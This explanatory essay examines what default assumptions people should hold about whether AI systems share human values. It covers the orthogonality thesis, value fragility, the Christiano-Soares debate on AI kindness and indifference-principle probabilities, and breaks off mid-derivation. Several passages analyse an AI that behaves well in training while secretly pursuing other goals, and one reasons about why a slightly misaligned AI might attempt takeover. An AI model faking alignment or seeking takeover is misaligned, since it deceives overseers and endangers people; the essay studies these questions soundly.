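# Default assumptions about whether AI systems share values with humans and with each other

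## Why anyone needs a default assumption about AI values

A default assumption about AI values is what someone believes an AI system wants before they have any specific evidence about that system. It can be a rough belief ("probably a lot like us") or a probability. Forecasters, regulators and others who deal with AI from outside the laboratory need one because they have to make decisions about systems whose aims they cannot check directly. Engineers create a modern AI model by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than by writing its aims into code. Nobody can reliably tell from the finished numbers what the model will pursue.

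Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to let an AI system run its purchasing. The officials have a good test record and the developer's account of how it built the system, but they know nothing about the system's inner workings. They could think of it as being like a foreign civil servant, odd in some ways but motivated by concerns they would recognise, or as something that acts like a civil servant for reasons no civil servant has ever had. The test record is consistent with both views, but they call for quite different safeguards.

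An agent's values are what it pursues or prefers for its own sake. Philosophers also call these final goals, as opposed to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only as means. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) uses the stock example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It may work hard at mining ore, but it cares about ore only as raw material. The distinction is not always this clear. When Scrooge becomes warm and cheerful, one can say that he has a new final goal, or that he has found a better route to the happiness he always wanted, and Petersen doubts that a sharp boundary separates the two descriptions. Valuing something is easier to distinguish from understanding it, since a con artist can understand trust very well without valuing it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) suggests that an agent may not have a motivation unless that motivation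 affects its decisions. On that view, writing a fluent paragraph about kindness is not enough to show that a chatbot values kindness.

An unaligned AI is one that does not share the preferences of the people its makers built it to serve. The term covers any degree of difference. A paperclip maximiser is unaligned, and so is an AI that agrees with people about nearly everything but cares less than they do about preserving nature. Matthew Barnett, who has since co-founded the AI company Mechanize, raises the second possibility in his essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024).

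In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge body of data, most of it human writing: given the start of an encyclopedia article or a chat-room conversation, it has to guess what comes next. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. GPT-2, an early language model, had only the prediction stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that newer models also train on data such as computer-generated maths problems and the verdicts of other AI models. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) complain that developers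 try to align a model with human values only once its core capabilities are in place, and they say this order produces value systems that aren't deeply rooted. Much of the disagreement is about whether pretraining on human text has already partly aligned the model with human values by then.

### Three starting positions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI values to be alien by default. On their book's website, the page *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...* forecasts "many motives that have little in common with what animates human beings". In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they grant that there are many ways an AI could end up with slightly human-like preferences, but argue that most of them would do people no good. For example, an AI that wants free people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might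 hold people to the moral outlook of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not forecasts, to illustrate their claim that caring about humans in the right way is a small target that a hurried developer will probably miss.

Barnett, by contrast, thinks the preferences of an unaligned AI will most likely be "similar to, but not exactly like" those implicit in its training data. If developers pretrain their systems largely on human data, that data will contain many human concepts about what is worth having, and Barnett presumes these will play a large part in forming the AI's preferences. He concedes that an AI could learn the concepts without adopting the preferences, but he sees little reason, before examining the evidence, to expect anything as random as a desire for paperclips.

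Default assumptions about AI values affect what people recommend in practice. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, says he would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and give them some control of the future, much as he would with human children who did not share his exact values. His position rests heavily on both his view that even very alien beings could matter morally and his expectation that the AIs will share human social and moral concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the opposite, warn against rushing to build superintelligence.

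Others accept neither default. They think nobody can say what an AI will probably want without knowing something about the process that selects it, such as the data, the scoring, the commercial pressures, and the engineers who keep one version and scrap another. They especially distrust counting arguments, which are inferences from "there are more possible AIs of this kind" to "an actual AI will probably be of this kind". Calling an AI a random draw from the possibilities is uninformative until someone specifies how the draw works. A person can hold this view and still give a counting argument a little weight, and less the further it is from how developers actually train systems.

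The ministry cannot avoid making an assumption about the purchasing system's values. Whether it approves or rejects the system, it acts as though some range of probabilities were right. When there is a deadline, having "no default" therefore means asking the developer for more information about how it selected the system, and distrusting extreme probabilities until it answers.

How much the default assumption matters also depends on the kind of AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about systems that pursue long-range goals with enormous power. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motives would be a real problem in such systems, but notes that human-like motives with small flaws would be too. It argues that developers need not build such systems, and that alien motives are therefore less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, especially at intermediate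 levels of capability.

### What the orthogonality thesis does and does not claim

Much of the case for assuming by default that AI values are alien rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A superintelligent AI could therefore have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only fundamental goal. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complicated goals, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

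Bostrom argues that an agent could be very intelligent and still want to count sand, despite the objection that a clever enough agent would notice that this is pointless. He finds some support in David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without a desire. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as an agent could have some standing desire strong enough to override whatever it came to believe about morality. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who minds pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain due on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence in the thesis.

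Petersen is not so sure that he could. He discusses Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a woman named Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to stop herself in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment. She seems to be planning badly, as well as having an odd preference. This objection is strong against goals that put an agent in conflict with its later self. The goal of counting sand does not obviously do that, although Petersen thinks the demand for coherence applies well beyond cases like Hortense's.

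*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens offered to pay people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. The article infers the weak form from this, which is that some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal for its own sake is no harder than pursuing it for pay. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis than Bostrom's. It begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible, both as idealised mathematical constructions and as physical machines.

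In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) drew a picture closely tied to the thesis. All human beings fit into a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot holds "transhuman" minds, which are smarter than people but still people in some sense. A wider region holds whatever those minds might grow into, and the whole sphere holds all possible minds. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human being resembles a petunia. Bostrom opens his paper with much the same image. He adds that an AI could be less human-like than an alien, because the alien would have evolved and so might care about food, injury or its young.

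Yudkowsky considered only the minds that a description of a trillion bits or fewer can specify. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions, so a claim that all of these minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has that many chances to be true. He concluded only that we should resist generalising over all possible minds. This counts equally against the claim that every AI will come to love us and the claim that every AI will be indifferent to us.

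People often miss a step at this point. The thesis and the picture both concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a forecaster wants to know which are probable. Write *H* for the set of possible minds with human-like values, and *p(m)* for the probability that the actual business of building AI produces the mind *m*. The forecaster is after

$$P(H) = \sum_{m \in H} p(m).$$

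The orthogonality thesis implies that minds with human-like values can exist at almost every level of intelligence, and so can minds without them. It doesn't determine how likely an AI is to have human-like values. Suppose only four minds were possible and one of them had human-like values. If developers picked one at random, the chance of human-like values would be 25%. If their methods produced the human-like mind 97 times in 100 and each of the others once, the chance would be 97%. The thesis holds in both cases. Deriving the 25% figure from it requires a further premise, such as the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when nothing favours one over another.

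According to Arbital, the orthogonality thesis implies nothing about whether researchers would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice AI, since both are possible designs. The thesis does rule out a guarantee that an AI will be nice. Researchers could build a nice AI, but if they try and fail, the AI will not automatically decide to be nice instead. Bostrom likewise notes that giving an AI some chosen goal may be logically possible without being easy in practice.

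Bostrom also makes a separate claim about likelihood, that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Petersen disputes how simple such goals are. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, would need some way to determine whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could hold no paper. Programmers could never settle all such questions in advance, so Petersen argues that a superintelligence with any goal of real complexity would have to learn that goal. This means reasoning about final goals, and he thinks ethics can enter into that reasoning. He concludes that an ethical superintelligence is more probable than Bostrom allows. Much of this argument is controversial, and Petersen himself cites the worry that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. But it is an argument about *p*, which is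 the kind the forecaster needs. Quintin Pope makes another in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. However large the space of minds, he expects the AIs that people actually make to occupy a small corner of it, partly because they learn from human-written text.

### Behaviour, origin and mechanism

Evidence about *p* for a particular system can come from what the system does, how it came to exist, or the internal processes that produce its choices. Knowledge of those processes is called mechanistic information. It would be the most direct evidence of the three, but the ministry lacks it.

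AI systems produce plenty of behaviour to observe, but it is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a model's declarations of friendliness because its developers trained it repeatedly until it made them. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* argues more generally that behaviour leaves many features of an AI's goals open, so training on behaviour specifies those goals very imprecisely. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the same reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. This is a fair objection to treating good behaviour as worthless evidence. But the comparison relies on our already knowing that coworkers are human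 and have the usual human motives, and whether we can assume such motives in an AI is what is in dispute.

Knowing how an AI was made can fill some of that gap, and the way AIs are made has changed since the early arguments. In 2016 Petersen summarised Bostrom's worry as there being "no special reason" to expect shared values, since evolution had not shaped the machine as it shaped people, with their need for companionship or salty snacks. Evolution still has not shaped AI, but a model trained on an enormous quantity of human writing has a link to human concerns that Petersen's summary does not mention. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such training makes human concepts more likely to appear in an AI's preferences, but they argue on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that this "doesn't help much".

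Bostrom lists three ways to anticipate what a superintelligence will do, even if it is too complex for people to analyse. If its designers were competent, their intentions are a guide to its goals. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives, though the copying could corrupt them. Whatever its final goals, it will probably find certain means useful, such as staying in existence. None of these methods requires information about the system's internal mechanisms, and the first two infer its goals from how it was made.

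A default matters most when the other evidence is weak. In an example with invented numbers, one official at the ministry starts with a 50% chance that the purchasing system has human-like values, and a colleague starts with 1%. Both judge that a system with such values would be three times as likely as one without them to produce the clean test record. Bayes' rule multiplies each official's starting odds by three, so the first goes from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, and the second from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. They have read the same file and still disagree about whether to sign. If they then learn of a mechanistic finding, independent of the test record, that is a thousand times as likely if the values are human-like, the first official's estimate rises above 99.9% and the second's to about 97%.

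## Saying which similarity is meant

People who say that an AI "shares our values" may have any of several claims in mind. For the ministry's purchasing system, they might mean that:

- it has the same moral concepts, so it can tell a bribe from a discount;
- it behaves alike in ordinary cases, and turns down bribes in the sort of tender the ministry has already seen;
- it has the same preferences, and wants honest purchasing for its own sake;
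- it has the same values on reflection, meaning the values it would hold after learning more and thinking longer, by standards it accepts;
- it would produce a future that people would rate highly if it had the power to shape one.

A system can recognise a bribe and still take it, or refuse bribes only because it expects an audit. Two officials who both want honest purchasing today might disagree after years of thought, with one deciding that the rules matter in themselves and the other that only the results matter. Even an AI that would reach exactly the right values on reflection could do serious damage by making a mistake or by acting before it had reflected.

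A good future may not require AIs to share people's preferences, because an AI that wanted only to carry out people's intentions might serve them well. Yudkowsky and Soares accept on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that developers could in principle aim for an AI that does "what we mean", which would spare them from listing every human desire. But they think today's training methods are nowhere near precise enough to produce one. They also warn against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could act that way for many different reasons.

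### Understanding human values and having them

The longest-running dispute about these distinctions is over whether a model that understands human values therefore has them. It goes back to Yudkowsky's story about a device that grants wishes. A man whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the device throws her out. He wanted her alive and unhurt, but he left that out of the wish.

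Modern language models rarely misread people so badly, so some observers concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had overestimated the problem. His colleagues replied that they had always expected an advanced AI to know what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to care.

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) places a third task, specifying human values, between understanding them and caring about them. To specify human values is to produce a function that people can consult, which takes any outcome and returns how good it is. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, so people couldn't use it this way. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended by their instructions. Barnett took this as evidence that it was on the way to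 specifying human values adequately, meaning "about as good as humans". He explicitly did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. He complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had once presented both specifying and caring as hard, and should admit that specifying had turned out easier. As evidence of the institute's earlier view, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares called Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because it follows its instructions too literally, a fairly realistic picture of AI.

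Soares replied that answering ethical questions had never been the hard part of specifying an AI's goal. A model may know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but it is much harder to name something that would still be worth having after a superintelligence had pursued it with all its power. Soares didn't think ordinary people could do this directly either, so matching them was not enough. He thought careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the AI at whatever they would want if they were wiser. But pointing it at a language model's picture of those people would be riskier, since small errors in the picture could grow into large differences in the result.

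Barnett and Soares use "human values" to mean different things. Barnett means roughly what people say when asked, and GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a model can reproduce that. Soares means something closer to what people would value on reflection. Nobody has a list of correct answers for that, so a model's good answers to familiar dilemmas are much weaker evidence about it.

Whether the model cares is a separate question. In his Shortform posts, Barnett finds it more plausible that GPT-4 would keep behaving well in new situations, much as a person would, than that it is faking good behaviour. He doesn't think this settles the question for AIs smarter than people.

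Pessimists argue that understanding should come more easily than caring. False beliefs lead to false predictions, which training corrects, and a model that reasons badly about economics will probably reason badly about chemistry too. But a wrong preference need not cause any mistakes. Suppose developers want an AI to value diamonds, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds for now will get it more digits later, it will do as well in training as an AI that wants diamonds.

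Critics answer that developers decide what training corrects. If half of the examples test for decent conduct, training penalises indecent conduct as much as factual errors. It will keep penalising a model that has learned never to lie until the model learns that one may lie to a Nazi. This is a good answer for any flaw that graders can see in the model's behaviour, but it doesn't help with the AI that secretly wants digits of pi, because that AI makes no visible mistakes. Whether training is likely to produce such an AI is a separate question.

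### Similar to whom?

Human beings don't agree with one another either, so "similar to human values" needs a baseline. The natural one is the distance between two people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the public gives the same answer to each question in a long yes-or-no survey, and the other 20% gives the opposite one. Two people picked at random will agree on a given question with probability

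$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

An AI's rate of agreement with people should be compared with the rate at which people agree with each other. If two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time, an AI that agrees with a randomly chosen person 65% of the time is only three points below the human baseline. Comparing it with perfect agreement would make the gap look like 35 points.

By the same arithmetic, an AI that always gives the majority answer will agree with a random person 80% of the time, which is more often than two random people agree with each other. It would score as more similar to people than a typical person does, even though hardly anybody holds the majority view on every question. Anyone who measures the preferences of real models therefore has to say whether they are comparing the models with individuals or with an average.

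How similar values are also depends on which individuals are compared. A person's values are closer to a sibling's than to a medieval monk's. For the ministry, it may be useful to compare the AI system with the official who would otherwise do the purchasing, who also has private interests and blind spots.

Another weakness of surveys as a measure of distance is that they mostly ask about things on which people differ. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people share an enormous number of values without noticing, because they nearly always deal with other people. Surveys don't ask, for example, whether respondents would mind living through the same day for ever. So an AI could match a stranger's answers on every survey and still lack a value that all the respondents share.

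### When a small difference is ruinous

Yudkowsky based an argument on such a case in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind that had almost all of human value but lacked the wish to avoid repetition. It might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that made real discoveries but had no conscious experience and so could not enjoy them, though he didn't know whether such a mind was possible. He claimed that losing any one of several parts of human value would make the future worthless, but he did not claim this of every part.

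These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares now say they don't consider an AI that lacks only a taste for novelty a plausible outcome. Engineers skilled enough to give an AI everything else would almost surely be able to stop it from acting on its own before they had finished.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility more generally, as the claim that when two agents' values differ slightly on reflection, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be worth little by the other's. He separates this from the claim that agents who start out slightly different will still differ after reflection. Either could be true without the other. If both were true, people would have reason to dread one another's ideal futures as well as an AI's. Carlsmith doubts that things are so bad. He expects that small variations on a single person would often end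 up with the same values, and he would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great.

A toy example shows how much depends on the way values combine. An agent has 100 units to divide among ten goods. A values all ten, and B values only nine of them. Suppose first that A's utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts:

$$U_A = \sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2} + \dots + \sqrt{x_{10}}.$$

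Each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, so A does best by putting 10 units into each of the ten goods, for a utility of 10√10, or about 31.6. B's utility is the same except that it leaves out the tenth good, so B puts 100/9 units into each of the other nine. This gives A a utility of 9√(100/9), or 30.0. A still gets about 95% of its maximum, even though B made every decision and placed no value on the tenth good.

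Now suppose that each agent multiplies the amounts instead of adding their square roots:

$$U_A = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_{10}.$$

Both agents choose the same splits as before, but B's split has a zero in the tenth place, so A's utility is now zero. The lists of goods differ by one item in both cases. Whether that difference is harmless or ruinous for A depends only on whether more of the other goods can make up for the missing one. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because it seems that nothing else could replace novelty or consciousness. Losing vanilla ice cream would be closer to the sum, because other goods could make up for it.

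Carlsmith's claim is symmetrical. If A and B differ slightly, each should expect little from a future that the other has optimised. In the toy example, though, the losses are not always equal. With sums of square roots, A's best split also gives B about 95% of B's maximum. With products, it gives B about 39%, while B's best split gives A nothing. B is better off in that case because A wants everything B wants, plus one more thing.

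The symmetry matters for how an AI might behave as well as for how people would judge the result. If humans stay in charge and eventually optimise the future for their own values, an AI with slightly different values may regard that future as nearly worthless, and so have a reason to attempt a takeover even if it was unlikely to succeed. Carlsmith notes that value fragility matters less where a takeover would be very easy, since an AI that would get 99% of what it wanted without one might still take over to get the last 1%.

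All of this depends on several conditions, one of which is that somebody optimises very hard. Consider an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. In everyday work, its choices will mostly match those of an AI with the right ideas. Their choices diverge when a powerful search reaches unusual options that score well by one AI's ideas and terribly by the other's. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. Carlsmith thinks that some degree of extreme optimisation is important to the argument, but that nobody has worked out how much it takes, or for which differences in values.

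How satisfied one agent would be with another's ideal future also depends on what each of them values. Someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist will be satisfied with a paperclip maximiser's future, though the maximiser won't be satisfied with theirs. People who care mainly about preventing suffering can put up with a universe of paperclips or rocks, since neither suffers. An agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and have little use for the rest. It might also care about keeping its promises and not only about how the universe ends up, in which case it is less clear what optimising its values would mean. If each agent cares somewhat about how things go by the other's standards, each one's future will contain some of what the other wants.

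"Slightly different" can mean several things. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, from the AI safety research group Dovetail Research, examines tests that an AI's values might pass while still being ruinous. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches that together have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last one causes a crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1.0, so it will choose the crash.

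The result is worse when the range of outcomes is continuous. Some catastrophic values pass the test no matter how rarely it allows the AI's values to differ from human ones by more than a set tolerance. The proof adds strong approval for the outcome people like least and those very close to it, a range too narrow for the test to exclude.

It is also not enough for the AI to value everything that people value. The team imagines a restaurant AI that wants more meals served and happier customers. Some ways of weighing the two would lead it to sacrifice customer satisfaction completely to serve more meals, though it would still prefer happier customers if the number of meals stayed the same.

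The paper acknowledges that it proves only that such values exist. The spikes are unnatural, and the proofs give no reason to think that training would produce them.

A stricter kind of similarity does rule out disaster. Let *V* be how much people value each outcome and *U* how much the AI does, and suppose the two never differ by more than δ anywhere. If *u* is the AI's favourite outcome and *v* is people's favourite, then

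$$V(u) \ge U(u) - \delta \ge U(v) - \delta \ge V(v) - 2\delta.$$

People lose at most 2δ, however hard the AI optimises. The Dovetail team agrees that such a bound rules out the most severe cases, but doubts that anyone could establish one in practice, because a large error in even a narrow range of cases would violate it. An AI that is slightly wrong everywhere is therefore much safer than one that is exactly right almost everywhere but badly wrong in one place, though it is hard to distinguish the two from test results.

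### Whether a little care would be enough

In the multiplied version of the toy example, B can raise A's utility substantially by caring only slightly about the tenth good. If B gives it one unit out of the hundred and puts 11 into each of the others, A's utility rises from zero to about 24% of its maximum. Similarly, one might hope that an AI that took over the world would care about people very slightly, and would spend a tiny part of an enormous budget on keeping them alive and well.

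Soares and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued about this in 2023. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thought Soares and Yudkowsky were far too sure that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for raw materials. He defined kindness as caring whether the weak creatures that happen to exist get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. He estimated that humans would spend much more than a millionth. He thought a trillionth might be enough to save humanity, so anyone confident that everyone will die must also be confident that AIs will be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

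One objection is that humans happen to be kind and are wrongly treating their own quirk as normal, as if they expected an AI to like art just because people do. Christiano replied that kindness is different from art because any species about to build a powerful AI, even one with no kindness, would want to know whether the AI will spare it. People did not pick this question because they are kind, so their own kindness is fair evidence, even if it is only one case.

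He also responded to Yudkowsky's list of the accidents that made humans kind, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to predict others. He argued that if many separate factors each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some factors of their own. For instance, models learn to imitate kind people, and developers reward them for seeming kind. He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution stopped optimising humans while they were still not very intelligent, whereas developers keep optimising an AI as it gets smarter and might eventually train the kindness out. He thought this would happen only if kindness was a handicap in training.

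Soares agreed that a trillionth would give people a decent chance of an enjoyable future if the AI spent it in precisely the right way. His best point was that there are a great many ways to satisfy someone's preferences, and it isn't obvious what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, including whether the baby would get to grow up. He also doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted, because people's concern for the aliens would be mixed up with everything else they valued. An AI's concern for people would likewise be mixed up with its own values, which might be much stranger. In the toy example, B might spend its one unit on something that only resembles the tenth good.

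Christiano thought this made helping sound much harder than it is. He argued that most people who try to help someone and find that the person hates it will try something else, and that noticing that people object to being murdered doesn't require a deep theory of human values. Soares answered that he worried less about help people would hate at the time than about the possibility that they might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start.

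Christiano's argument is stronger on the narrow question of survival. Soares gives many examples of how an AI's slight care for people could go wrong, but people survive in a good number of them, and he said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to expect an AI to keep people and warp them rather than kill them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, later offered a similar guess that if AIs take over, about half of the people then living die in expectation, and the chance of outright extinction is around 25%.

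Surviving is a much weaker standard than living in a future that people would rate highly, and Soares's point still applies to the higher standard. A mind with enough stray preferences to be a little kind could also be a little cruel, and Christiano accepted that an AI might care about what happens to people in ways that conflict with their own wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even if humanity lived contentedly on a billionth of the universe, losing the rest would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

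## Assigning probabilities to unknown values without evidence

Once the ministry's officials have agreed which similarity they mean, they still need a probability that the purchasing system has it. Suppose for now that they have no evidence, not even the test record. The traditional rule for this situation is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2009) argues for the rule as follows. If a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe something, then a person with no reason to prefer one possibility to another has equal reason to believe each.

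The rule works well for dice. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of 1/6. As *What makes a probability question well defined part II* explains, swapping two faces changes nothing that the person knows, so it shouldn't change their answer. All six faces must therefore have the same probability. If the 1 had a probability of 50%, so would every other face, and the total would be 300% instead of 100%.

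The rule has also had some serious scientific successes. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the viscosity of a gas by deciding which cases to treat as equally possible. Maxwell's result about how density affects viscosity seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

With a die, everyone lists the same six possibilities. Problems arise when there are several reasonable lists. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, drawn at random. He asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle. Each side lies half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side if it passes closer to the centre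 than that.

- Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end at random on the circumference. The chord is longer if it ends on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius at random, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point is on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
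- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer if the point falls in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity. Bertrand thought none of the answers was right or wrong, because the question was badly posed.

### Three ways to divide up an AI's possible values

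The officials can have the same problem with the purchasing system. For example, one official might reason that the system's values either resemble human values or don't, and so give resemblance a probability of 1/2.

A colleague writes down ten separate human concerns, such as honesty, fairness and dislike of cruelty. The system could have or lack each of them, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If they are all equally likely, the probability that it has all ten is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If eight concerns are enough for resemblance, the probability is

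$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{45+10+1}{1024} = \frac{56}{1024},$$

or about 5.5%.

Another colleague asks where the system's values could have come from. They might come from the human data it learned from, from its designers' intentions, or from training that accidentally rewarded something nobody wanted. Two of the three would make its values resemble human ones, so this official puts the probability of a resemblance at 2/3.

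All three officials have applied the principle of indifference correctly, and none of them has any evidence that the others lack. Their answers also depend on arbitrary choices of detail. If the official with the list had split it into a hundred finer concerns and required eighty of them, the probability would have been less than one in a billion, even though the standard would still be 80%. The reasoning behind the answer of 1/2 also gives a probability of 1/2 that the system wants paperclips above all else, and 1/2 that it wants to count grains of sand above all else. These two possibilities and human-like values are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 3/2.

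Some ways of listing the possibilities are clearly worse than others. Huemer imagines telling someone that he has a playing card in his pocket. The chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. One could instead say that the card is a three, a four or something else, and that a four is either a club or not, which makes the chance 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Nobody is tempted by that answer because the 52 cards are obviously the right list, but no list of possible AI values is obviously right in the same way.

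Treating every combination of the ten concerns as equally likely also prevents learning. Suppose the officials discover that the system has the first nine concerns. The two remaining combinations, one with the tenth concern and one without it, are still equally likely, so the probability of the tenth is 1/2, just as it was at the start. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point about ravens. If someone has seen 100 of 1,000 ravens, all of them black, and gives equal weight to every way of colouring the other 900 black or white, the probability that all the ravens are black is one in 2⁹⁰⁰.

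One could instead give equal probability to each possible number of concerns, from zero to ten. The chance of all ten is then 1/11, and the chance of at least eight is 3/11, or about 27%. After finding the first nine, the officials would give the tenth a probability of 10/11. This seems much more sensible, because a system with nine human concerns probably got them from some source that may well have supplied the tenth too.

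### Starting with whatever explains the rest

Huemer proposes repairing the principle of indifference by applying it to the most basic facts in the order of explanation and working out other probabilities from those. In one example, someone draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, then switches a lamp on if it is red and off otherwise. Treating on and off as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that the lamp is on, but treating the three colours as equally likely gives 1/3. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the marble's colour determines whether the lamp is on, and not the other way round.

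Huemer's rule also gives an answer when two ways of listing the possibilities seem equally natural. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. How likely is it that she took less than an hour and a half? If every duration is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every average speed between 50 and 100 miles per hour is equally likely, the answer is 2/3, since she must average more than 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer prefers 2/3 because her speed explains how long the trip took.

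In the ministry's case, this counts strongly against "similar or not". Whether an AI's values resemble human values depends on something earlier, just as whether the lamp is on does. The official who asked about sources seems to have done better, but one system could get some of its values from each of the three sources, so they are not mutually exclusive as the three marbles are. There is also no reason to think the list is complete.

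Other facts are more basic than these on Huemer's view, which treats the parts of a thing as more basic than the whole. He imagines an artificial brain in one of 4 million possible physical states, 100,000 of which are painful. He puts the probability that it is in pain at 2.5%, whereas treating "pain, pleasure or neither" as equally likely would have made it 1/3. By the same logic, the officials should perhaps consider every possible setting of the billions of numbers inside the AI model and ask what share of them would produce human-like values, which is how some counting arguments begin.

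But Huemer made the brain artificial so that readers couldn't use what they know about the states brains are usually in. With an AI model, people know that a training run set the numbers, and Huemer treats causes as more basic than their effects. The officials should therefore go back another step, to the training, where they have little reason to be indifferent because they can find out what data and rewards the developer used.

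Huemer accepts that people often don't know what the most basic facts are. He suggests they use the most basic ones they know of and revise their probabilities if they discover more basic ones. If neither of two lists is more basic, he thinks there may be no determinate probability. His rule is useful for rejecting bad starting points, but for AI values it mostly helps the officials decide what to investigate.

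### Using symmetries

Jaynes thought that Bertrand's problem had a right answer. The argument is the same as the one about swapping the faces of a die. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size, its position or the direction from which anyone is looking at it, so the single answer, if there is one, can't depend on any of these.

Since direction doesn't matter, only the distance between the chord's midpoint and the centre does. Since size doesn't matter either, Jaynes showed that the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance *r* of the centre of a circle of radius *R* must have the form

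$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^q$$

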